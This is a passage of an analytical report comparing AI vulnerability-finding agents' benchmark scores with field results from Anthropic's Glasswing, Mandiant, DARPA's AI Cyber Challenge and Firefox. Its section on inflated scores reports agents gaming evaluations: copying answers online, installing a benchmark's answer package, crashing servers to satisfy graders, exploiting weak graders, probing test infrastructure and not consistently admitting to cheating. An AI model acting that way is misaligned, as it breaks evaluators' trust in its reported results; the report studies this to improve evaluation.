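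These findings were "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis before triage. Six security firms engaged by Anthropic then try to reproduce them. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic (2026), whose public dashboard also includes findings by other Claude models.

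| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, 94% of those they had reviewed. Even if some of the verdicts were wrong, this is strong evidence that the model finds real bugs in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about the other 31,590 candidates, because the firms did not review a random sample. Anthropic prioritizes findings of high or critical severity. In May, the model had rated 27% of all candidates as high or critical, but these made up most of the findings that people had assessed. The share of real bugs among the remaining candidates could be higher or lower than 94%.

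In May, Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical would be confirmed. It extrapolated from the findings in this group that reviewers had already assessed, 62.4% of which they had confirmed as both real and high or critical in severity. The projection holds only if the remaining findings resemble the assessed ones.

Anthropic's "confirmed" category also includes real bugs that someone had already reported, and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because attackers cannot normally reach the code or because the project does not try to defend against that kind of attack. Some of these are correctness bugs rather than vulnerabilities under the definition used here.

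Google's Mandiant division also relies on people to check findings. Its Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness (AVDH) passes work through a sequence of specialized agents, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. The first agent maps the code and decides which parts to skip, and a person reviews its plan. Later agents find the points where outside input enters, gather related code such as permission checks, and propose flaws, including missing authorization. Several agents then judge each proposed flaw, and another combines their judgments into a verdict. Mandiant's consultants try to reproduce every flaw the agents confirm and discard those they can't.

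In ten months, AVDH produced tens of thousands of findings. During an investigation into stolen corporate code, it found more than 100 high-severity flaws in two days. People had reproduced these flaws, but the count is Mandiant's own and the code was private. The published totals also omit how many findings Mandiant's consultants rejected, which would show how well the agents judge their own work.

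Researchers from the security companies TrendAI and CHT Security took three days to build a system that looks for flaws in WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for websites. The system reads a plugin's code, sets up a working copy and tests suspected flaws through a browser. In 72 hours of scanning, it found more than 300 critical zero-days at an average cost of about $20 each, according to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*. Testing in the working copy removed more than 80% of the false positives, and the researchers checked every remaining finding by hand.

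Steven Yu, a threat researcher at TrendAI, calculated the $20 average from the tokens the system used. Checking each flaw by hand took another 30 to 60 minutes, or 150 to 300 hours of skilled work for 300 flaws, which probably cost more than the model did. Yu also warned that the price depends heavily on how secure the code is. Volunteers without a security budget maintain many of the more than one million WordPress plugins, so spending the same $20 on well-defended commercial software might turn up nothing.

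According to Yu, the agent could not test exploits that needed a working payment key, a valid user account or a code sent by text message. It also stopped when only a person could say whether a feature was intended. Both obstacles can also arise with the invoice flaw.

Smaller studies suggest that agents also find flaws in code that specialists have already reviewed. The security company Forescout told Infosecurity Magazine (2026) that agents had found four zero-days in OpenNDS, a widely used network program. One was in code that Forescout's researchers had already analysed by hand without noticing it. A single case does not show how often this happens, and Forescout counted its own results.

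### Planted and natural flaws in one competition

None of these campaigns can measure recall. The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, came closer by planting flaws in real open-source projects. In the August 2025 final, seven automated systems that combined language models with fuzzing and other conventional tools ran for about 143 hours without human help.

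DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). DARPA first gave the total as 70, so some accounts still quote a detection rate of 77%. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws.

The 86% is the combined result of seven systems, not the result of any one. The competition also helped the systems. Cen Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, explain that the organizers supplied build tools and fuzzing entry points, so the systems did not have to work out where to send their inputs. For 30 of the 63 flaws, the organizers also identified the code change that contained the mistake, which was at most 1,407 lines long. They wrote most of the flaws by hand to avoid contamination, but modelled them on known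 vulnerabilities.

The same systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C code and 12 in Java, and every team found at least one. The organizers had included eight challenges, out of 48 scored, that contained no planted flaw and tested only the search for unknown ones. Comparing the 18 with the 54 planted flaws found is hard to interpret because the projects may have contained 20 reachable natural flaws or 2,000. Calculating recall would require an estimate of how many remain undiscovered.

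DARPA counted both the planted and the natural flaws. It could check the planted ones against a list, but the natural ones still had to go to maintainers when it announced the results. The maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws, which confirms that it was real but means the system's discovery added little.

### What maintainers accept

A security firm can confirm that a program crashes, but the maintainers know more about whether the crash matters, because they know which inputs the program receives, what they have promised to protect and which problems they are already working on. Their verdicts are harder to find than the totals published by those who report the bugs. In the Glasswing figures, "acknowledged" means only that a maintainer responded to the report, so the 3,635 acknowledged findings may include some that maintainers rejected.

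Maintainers have given Claude's findings lower severity ratings overall than Claude did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared the ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that high. Maintainers usually publish a rating only when they issue an advisory, so these are mostly findings they took seriously. The disagreement could be larger across all reports.

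Garrity also questioned the high rate of confirmed findings because Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings from its public ledger, more than the 202 it listed as fixed. The withdrawals are weak evidence of false alarms, since Anthropic's definition includes findings that duplicated a known issue and entries that it replaced after editing the details. A stronger criticism is that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings at the time, about twice as many as the ledger. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of one another.

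A maintainer's count can be very different, as it was for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described five findings that Mythos had reported. As Garrity summarizes his account, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives. If 94% of the model's findings were sound in every project, the chance of three or more false positives in five would be about one in 500. Either precision varies a good deal between projects, or curl's developers apply a stricter standard than Anthropic's reviewers. Both explanations are plausible, since developers have tested curl thoroughly for years and know exactly which situations can arise in it.

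Some valid findings reach maintainers after the flaw has been fixed. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck described a similar case, in which the security company AISLE had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. These findings show that the model can recognize real flaws, but they did not help the software's users. The problem is likely to grow while thousands of confirmed findings have yet to be written up. Of the 6,009 findings that outside firms had confirmed by November, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through that route.

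A maintainer may need hours to show that a plausible report is wrong, though someone with a chatbot can produce one in minutes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that, only a few months earlier, AI-written security reports were mostly known as "unwanted slop". Several major open-source projects responded to such reports by refusing all AI submissions, according to Help Net Security.

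Mozilla then changed its mind about the quality of such reports. Its early trials, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, had produced too many false positives to be practical. Its newer agents create and run a test case for each suspected bug, so they can discard any they cannot reproduce. Mozilla credits both this harness and more capable models for the improvement but does not separate their effects. Its own engineers tuned the system for Firefox, so the improvement may not extend to reports that outsiders send to small projects.

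Even good reports can overwhelm volunteer maintainers. Several told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Others asked to receive findings before any outside review. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without that review, and it warns that these may contain false positives. They make up almost two-thirds of its reports, so the 94% confirmation rate does not apply to most of what maintainers received.

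CVE counts are only a rough guide to how many vulnerabilities agents have found. Mozilla groups vulnerabilities found by its own staff under shared CVE IDs, and for Firefox 150 it placed 316 bugs under three IDs. AVDH has 12 public CVE IDs and about a dozen more flaws going through disclosure, but the 100 flaws it found in private code received no CVE IDs. For Glasswing, Anthropic counts 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, but one finding can have both.

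### What gets fixed

Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in Firefox 150, so they counted as fixed almost as soon as they became public. It rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, but in April 2026 it fixed 423. That total includes the 271, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 more that Mozilla found itself. Those 111 were split roughly evenly between other Mythos findings, findings by other models, and bugs found by fuzzing and similar methods.

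One of the bugs was 20 years old. Another, in the code for web page tables, had escaped fuzzers for years although a very small test case could trigger it. The main omission in Mozilla's account is how many of the agents' candidates its engineers rejected. Without that number, the 271 bugs are good evidence of useful discovery, but they cannot be used to calculate the agents' precision.

By contrast, of the 5,087 open-source findings from Glasswing that maintainers had received by November, 629 (about 12%) had a patch. When the first figures appeared, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called it suspicious that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a fix, and objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust.

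In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the small number of known patches: most reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure period, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first explanation has since become less convincing, because the 90 days ended in August for all 1,596 reports sent by 22 May. In November, Anthropic still knew of only 629 patches, including those for later reports. Even allowing for the duplicates it removed, a large share of the early reports had probably gone more than five months without a known patch.

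Overload remains a good explanation, and the comparison with Firefox supports it. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and they were fixing their own product, while volunteers who maintain an open-source library may have only a few hours a week. Anthropic reports a similar contrast between volunteer maintainers and its customers, who used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks of a new scanning tool's release. It attributes the speed largely to companies repairing their own code.

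The fix rate depends on both the quality of the findings and the time maintainers have to deal with them. The Glasswing data cannot separate these two factors, because a report goes unpatched whether the maintainer thinks the bug is unimportant or has no time to look at it. Paying maintainers to assess a random sample of unpatched reports would help to distinguish them.

Automatic repair could relieve some of this pressure. In DARPA's final, the systems wrote patches for 11 of the 18 natural flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 were in Java programs and that the systems repaired none of the six flaws in C. Maintainers must still check any patch that a competition accepts before they adopt it.

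### What attackers can use

A fixed vulnerability may never have been much use to an attacker, and Mozilla generally does not build exploits to check. It rates a bug as high severity based on symptoms, such as a memory error that AddressSanitizer detects, and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit any bug with those symptoms. This leaves more time for repairs and avoids dismissing a dangerous bug by mistake, but it also means that Mozilla did not confirm that all 180 high-severity bugs could be used to break into Firefox.

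Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Some of the agents' findings were ways out of the sandbox, and for these Mozilla let the model assume that an attacker already controlled the process inside it. The agents also tried many times to escape by a route that human researchers had used before, but these attempts failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to block that whole class of attack.

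Other findings were clearly dangerous. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that could forge security certificates. An attacker could have used the exploit to run a fake banking site that looked legitimate to the user's browser. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) checked how many AI-found vulnerabilities attackers are known to have used. He combined his own record of Anthropic's disclosures with a list kept by the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, for a total of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery. VulnCheck had confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026.

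On this evidence, attackers are about as likely to use an AI-found flaw as any other. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 14 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Garrity also calculated the two rates differently. The general rate divides all flaws newly seen under attack in those six months, including old ones, by the number of new CVE records. The AI rate may rise, because most of the AI-found flaws were recent and attackers had had less time to use them. For flaws that attackers began to use in early 2026, the median delay after publication was 80 days.

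Garrity examined Glasswing separately and found 126 published CVEs, of which attackers had used one. That flaw, in the publishing software Ghost, let strangers read a site's database without logging in, and VulnCheck saw attackers try it on its decoy servers. He concludes that the evidence so far does not justify the alarm about AI-found flaws. But successful defence would also keep the rate of attacks low, because if an agent finds a serious flaw and users install the fix before criminals learn of it, the flaw never appears on a list of exploited vulnerabilities.

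The data also leave out most of the flaws that attackers find for themselves. Garrity's lists depend on finders disclosing a flaw and crediting an AI tool, which criminals don't do. In May 2026, Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) described an exploit that criminals had prepared for a mass attack. Google's researchers inferred that a language model had helped write it, because the script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. These clues don't show whether an AI agent also found the flaw.

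## How large the gap is, and why it is hard to measure

Claude Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of the known flaws in the CyberGym benchmark. In Anthropic's open-source campaign, which began with the same model, outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, while maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings they received. Subtracting these percentages does not measure the gap, because the first is a share of known flaws, the second of reviewed findings and the third of findings delivered to maintainers. It would put the model's real-world performance either 11 points above its benchmark score or 71 points below it, depending on which field figure is used.

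### What each setting can measure

Precision and recall both use the number of true positives (TP), which are the agent's reports that describe a real vulnerability. False positives (FP) are reports that don't describe a real vulnerability, and false negatives (FN) are vulnerabilities the agent missed.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

An agent that finds 150 of the 200 flaws on a benchmark's list has a recall of 75%. A campaign on real software might also end with 150 confirmed vulnerabilities, but these could be 75% of the total or 5%, because nobody knows how many the agent missed.

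The false-positive rate is also hard to measure. It is usually defined as the share of harmless places in the code that the agent flags, but nobody knows which parts of a live codebase are harmless. Galea Curmi and Wilde therefore could not calculate it for Conduit, their codename for a production codebase whose flaws were not public when they scanned it. They instead gave the share of each model's reports that reviewers rejected or could not confirm, which is roughly one minus precision. For security findings, this share ranged from 5.5% to 34.5% across 24 pairings of model and harness. People call both measures the false-positive rate, so "a 10% false-positive rate" can mean either that nine in ten reports are sound or that the agent flags a tenth of the harmless places, which can be thousands of false alarms in a large codebase.

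### How rarity changes precision

Suppose a model examines 100,000 functions one at a time. It flags 80% of the vulnerable ones and also flags 10% of the harmless ones by mistake. Its precision then depends on how common vulnerable functions are:

| | Half are vulnerable | One in 1,000 is vulnerable | One in 1,000, with a checking stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions | 50,000 | 100 | 100 |
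| Correctly flagged | 40,000 | 80 | 76 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,990 | 10 |
| Precision | 89% | 0.8% | 88% |

In general, if $r$ is recall, $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ is the share of functions that are vulnerable,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The model is equally good in the first two columns. A test made of matched pairs, such as those in PrimeVul, resembles the first column, and a real codebase is closer to the second. According to *SEC-bench Pro*, earlier evaluations found high false-positive rates when models worked on real targets without known vulnerabilities. The rarity of vulnerabilities could by itself produce that result, even if the models were as capable on real targets as on the benchmark.

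The last column adds a checking stage that passes 95% of the true reports and 0.1% of the false ones. This restores most of the precision and loses four real findings, but the check has to be extremely strict. If it passed 1% of the false reports, precision would be 43%. If it passed 20%, roughly the share that live testing passed for the WordPress plugins, precision would be about 4%.

Real checks also discard valid findings. In the Conduit study, each model first reviewed its own reports. Galea Curmi and Wilde re-examined the reports that 12 of the models had rejected and found 455 valid findings, counting both vulnerabilities and correctness bugs. The same models had kept 3,979, or about 90% of the valid findings, with individual models keeping between 77% and 98%.

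An agent can also raise its precision by narrowing its search. If it searches only files in which one function in 20 is vulnerable, the same recall and false-alarm rate give a precision of 30% before any check. But it then misses every flaw in the files it skipped.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later take a second catch. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for vulnerabilities. If one search finds $n_1$ flaws, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ flaws appear in both, the estimated total is

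$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

For example, two searches that find 40 and 50 flaws, with 20 in common, suggest a total of 100.

Galea Curmi and Wilde ran every model twice on Conduit and published the overlaps, so it is possible to apply the formula to their results:

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Found in both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 178 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 82 | 62 | 120 |
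| Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 120 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 |

The four estimates for the same code range from 23 to 178. All are too low, because the 24 pairings together found 265 confirmed vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 confirmed an average of 121 per run, which is 68% of its own estimated total but at most 46% of the true total.

The estimates are too low because the formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent, and neither is true of two runs of the same model. Both runs find the obvious flaws and miss the ones the model cannot recognize, so the overlap is large and the estimated total is small. Running one model twice therefore estimates how many flaws that model can find rather than how many exist. Gemma is the extreme case. Its second run found everything from the first, so the formula implies that no flaws remain beyond the 23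 Gemma had already found.

The figure of 265 is not complete either. Of these vulnerabilities, 38 were each found by only one model, which suggests that further models would find more. Other experiments in the same study confirmed 65 findings, including some correctness bugs, that none of the main runs had reported. All the models searched the same 150 or so files, so none could find a flaw that was entirely outside those files.

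Two very different tools should give a better estimate than two runs of one model, but they can overestimate the total rather than underestimate it. If one tool is good at finding memory errors and the other at finding missing permission checks, they will share few findings, and the formula will give too high a total. The result also depends on correctly deciding when two reports describe the same flaw. Google's team measured a 25% overlap between Big Sleep and Fuzzilli by one method and about 60% by another. A difference of that size in $m$ would change the estimated total by a factor of 2.4.

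Planted flaws can be used to estimate the number of natural flaws, just as marked fish are used to estimate a fish population. In the final of DARPA's competition, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 natural ones. If both kinds were equally easy to find, the projects contained about 21 natural flaws (18 × 63/54). However, the systems had more help with the planted flaws, so the natural ones were probably harder to find and the true total is likely higher than 21.

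### What makes benchmark scores too high

**Contamination** can inflate benchmark scores, because an agent may recall a published solution instead of working one out. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared agents' scores on old CTF challenges with their scores in live contests, for which no solutions had yet been published. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two harnesses. The agents solved 14.4% of the tasks in NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from contests held between 2017 and 2023, but 6.3% of the tasks in five contests from 2025. Contamination may account for some of this drop, but the new challenges may also have been harder.

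In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the tasks the same and adding an instruction not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". Two models, each working on 180 tasks, solved 35 in total with the instruction and 49 without it, a relative drop of 29%. This is only suggestive evidence of contamination, because a difference of 14 tasks could partly be chance, and an agent that took the instruction literally would also stop using ordinary security knowledge.

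Benchmarks become more prone to contamination as they age, because maintainers publish fixes and other people write about them. Abdelnabi and colleagues also suspect that models trained on a benchmark's general format may score better even if they have never seen its tasks. Removing known answers from the training data would not solve that problem.

**Cheating** can give an agent an answer it has not memorized. When Lee and colleagues added web search to one of the harnesses, its score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. Human contestants also search the web, usually for techniques and similar cases. But the logs contained 71 cheating attempts, and in 63 of them the agent copied the secret string from an outside source. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every answer. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes the 71 cases as memorization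 and links them to the 29% drop, but the two results come from separate experiments.

Successful cheating was much rarer in other tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges. NIST traced these to four cases in which an agent, GPT-5 in three and o3 in one, found an answer online. The rate was higher, at least 4.8%, on an internal CAISI benchmark of known vulnerabilities, where agents satisfied the grader by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

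Models try to cheat in evaluations more often than they succeed. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it in some cyber evaluations without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these figures as minimums because its automated monitor can miss cases. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing scores, and knows of no successful cheating in its published results. Asking the models whether they cheated is a poor substitute for this review because they did not consistently disclose it.

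It is unclear whether models cheat more as they improve. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. But NIST cites an experiment in which more capable models generally cheated more on deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks.

Weak graders can reward a shortcut even if the agent never leaves the test environment. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang's *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes two such faults in their public benchmark of real web vulnerabilities. Some tasks required the agent to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether anything had contacted it, so agents contacted it themselves. Fixing this lowered success rates by up to 10%. In nine other tasks, the grader counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database never executed it. When Zhu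 and colleagues required agents to extract data instead, success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

In principle, the effect could be much larger. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an agent built to exploit graders scored 100% on six general-purpose benchmarks without solving any tasks. This shows that the graders were weak, but it doesn't show how often ordinary agents exploit them. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that a test environment for security agents should be harder to break into than the target itself. They suggest planting random values that an agent doing the task as intended has no reason to read, and paying for a separate agent to attack the benchmark before anyone relies on its scores.

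CAISI measured rates of successful cheating that are far too low to explain why CyberGym scores rose from about 20% to more than 80%. But the companies that reported most of the recent scores may not have checked their logs as closely as CAISI did.

**Hints and repeated attempts** make benchmark tasks easier than field work. In a typical CTF challenge, as *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* points out, someone has already identified the target, a vulnerability is known to exist and nobody is defending the system. Many benchmarks also allow several attempts. If an agent succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in three is

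$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^3 \approx 66\%$$

A benchmark's grader picks out the successful attempt and ignores the others, but in real software every extra attempt can add false reports that someone has to investigate.

**The choice of flaws** may have a larger effect than any of these, because benchmarks consist of flaws that somebody has already found. OSS-Fuzz found all of those in CyberGym. An agent that scans the current version of the same projects must find flaws that fuzzing and years of review have missed.

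Suppose a program has 80 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, and an agent finds 90% of the easy flaws and 20% of the hard ones. Fuzzers find 70 of the easy flaws, the maintainers fix them, and a researcher builds a benchmark from those 70. The agent's expected recall on the benchmark is 90%. In the repaired program, it should find 9 of the 10 remaining easy flaws and 4 of the 20 hard ones, a recall of 43%. Recall drops even though the agent is equally skilled in both settings and nobody has cheated or given it a hint.

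### What makes benchmark scores too low

Crediting only one listed flaw per project can lower a score sharply, as it did for GPT-5.4 in CyberGym-E2E (22% instead of 66%).

An incomplete list also makes precision look worse than it is. Suppose 90 of an agent's 100 reports describe real vulnerabilities, but the benchmark lists only half of the vulnerabilities in the code. About 45 of the reports will match the list, so the grader will calculate a precision of about 45% instead of 90%.

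Some benchmark tasks are broken. Lee and colleagues set aside four NYU CTF Bench tasks they had used during development and found faults, including missing files and setup errors, in 26 of the other 206. If all 26 were impossible to solve, a perfect agent could score at most 87%. One of AISI's own evaluation tasks was also impossible, so an agent could only fail or cheat. AISI discovered this when a model's persistent attempts to reach the test infrastructure set off a security alert.

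These distortions vary widely in size and do not come close to cancelling out in any one benchmark. Scores on old CTF challenges were 2.3 times those in live contests, while GPT-5.4's score in CyberGym-E2E was three times as high when any flaw counted. A correction that suits one benchmark could therefore make another less accurate.

### The closest comparisons available

The Conduit study includes one comparison in which both numbers are a kind of recall. Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran four of their models on 21 CyberGym tasks, telling them which file contained the flaw but not describing it. The last column below is each model's average number of findings per run on Conduit, divided by the 265 that all models found together.

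| Model | CyberGym recall, file named | Share of known Conduit vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Composer-2.5 | 81% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 38% | 27% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19% | 8% |

All four models scored 11 to 46 points lower on Conduit than on the CyberGym tasks, and the real difference in recall is probably larger because Conduit must contain some vulnerabilities that no model found. However, much of the difference could come from the CyberGym tasks naming the file. Those tasks also used a different programming language and public flaws that the models might have seen in training. There were only 21 of them, so each one is worth almost five points.

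The best-matched comparison comes from *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark in a neighbouring field. It tests whether agents can defeat defences, which are image classifiers designed to resist adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a strict limit. It succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its original value.

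*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent on two sets of defences, with the same goal, tools and success rule for both. The first set has 24 defences from a self-study course, which the teachers rewrote to be simple and easy to analyse. The second has 51 implementations of defences from published research, left as their programmers wrote them. The first two rows below come from this version of the study, and the last two come from the later conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

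| Agent | Teaching defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The gap is between 33 and 62 points, which is too large for the small samples to explain. The teaching set is also a poor guide to which model is better on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 score almost the same on the teaching defences, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many real ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet does worse than its predecessor on the teaching set and better on the real set.

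Contamination probably had little effect on these results. Other researchers had already published successful attacks on some of the defences, but Carlini and colleagues found that even giving a model the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

The comparison has two main limits as evidence about vulnerability discovery. First, attacking a classifier is different from finding a missing permission check, and far fewer tutorials cover attacks on classifiers than common software attacks. Second, research code is usually messier than production code but much smaller. The agent also always has a known defence to attack, so the experiment measures the effect of real code but not the difficulty of deciding where to look. All the named models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the gap may have narrowed since.

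Part of the difference comes from ordinary programming errors. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. If all 16 belong to the real set, excluding them would raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that set from 22% (11 of 51) to 31% (11 of 35), still well below its 54% on the teaching set.

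Carlini and colleagues also recorded how far each attempt got. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first had to make the defended classifier run in a standard form, which it did for 31 of the 51 real defences. It then had to rewrite the classifier so that it could calculate how each pixel affected the answer, which worked for 22. A simple one-step attack succeeded on 13, and the full attack on 11. Of the agent's 40 failures, 20 came at the first step, before it had begun an attack.

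## The argument that better harnesses would close the gap

An agent that fails before it has begun its attack, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did in AutoAdvExBench, may simply have had a poor harness. The argument that better harnesses would close the gap has three premises:

1. Agents mostly fail at steps that the harness governs, namely tools, memory, search and checking.
2. With the same model, improving these steps raises success.
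3. The gains carry over to real software.

Even if all three are true, the gap could remain, because a harness that raises benchmark and field results by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged. Better harnesses would close the gap only if they improved field results more than benchmark results.

### Project Naptime

Google's Project Naptime showed early on how much a harness can matter. In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes small, artificially generated C++ programs with memory errors. Each model received a program's source code and had to reply with a single input that would trigger the error, without running the program or writing out any reasoning. Scores were very low, and Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

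Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero team, thought this test was unrealistically hard because finding vulnerabilities normally takes repeated guessing and checking. Their harness gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter for building inputs, a debugger for running the program and inspecting its state, and a reporting tool that automatically checked any claim of success. The model could explain its reasoning and take up to 16 steps per attempt.

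GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00. That comparison sets one attempt against at least ten, but Glazunov and Brand also repeated the original prompt up to 20 times, which allows a fairer one:

| Test and model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
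| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

The harness greatly improved scores on the buffer overflow tests, however many attempts the model had. It helped less on the memory corruption tests. GPT-4 Turbo originally scored 0.76 on these with Naptime, but this fell to 0.55 when Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut from the test programs. On the corrected tests, shown in the table, Naptime helped only over many attempts. With a single attempt, it was little better than the original prompt for GPT-4 Turbo and worse for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

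A harness fault can look like a model limit. The buffer overflow prompt originally omitted that the task was to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to 0.72 over 20 attempts. They also found that smaller models struggled to use several tools in sequence, so a richer harness may not help every model.

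Naptime is strong evidence that a better harness can raise the same model's score. It is much weaker evidence about real-world performance, because every test program was small and certain to contain a bug. Glazunov and Brand stressed that a large part of real security research is finding the right place to look.

### Why penetration-testing agents fail

A higher score doesn't reveal which steps had gone wrong before. To find out, Deng and colleagues examined the records of 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five penetration-testing agents. The runs came from three benchmarks:

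- **XBOW** has 104 web tasks that typically take one to three steps.
- **The PentestGPT benchmark** has 13 practice machines that an agent must take over completely.
- **GOAD** simulates a company network with five Windows hosts, where a successful attack takes five to ten linked steps.

Two researchers classified the failures independently and settled their disagreements. They put 42% in Type A, in which the agent describes the right approach but can't carry it out, for example because it lacks a tool, gets a command's syntax wrong or misreads the output. The other 58% were Type B, in which the agent has suitable tools and knowledge but manages the attack poorly. In 18% of all failures, the agent forgot a password it had found earlier, and in 16% it committed too soon to one approach. In 12% it kept exploring without acting on what it found, and in another 12% it completed individual steps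 but couldn't combine them into an attack.

Type B failures, which better tooling could not fix, were more common on longer tasks. They made up 32% of failures on XBOW and 79% on GOAD. Deng and colleagues tested the Type A diagnosis by giving one of the agents, the original PentestGPT, the tool documentation it lacked. Its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%.

Both types support the premise that agents fail at steps the harness controls, since a harness includes memory and planning as well as tools. But the record of a run only shows where the agent went wrong, and other changes might also have prevented the failure. Storing passwords outside the conversation would stop an agent from forgetting them, but using a model that keeps better track of long conversations might too.

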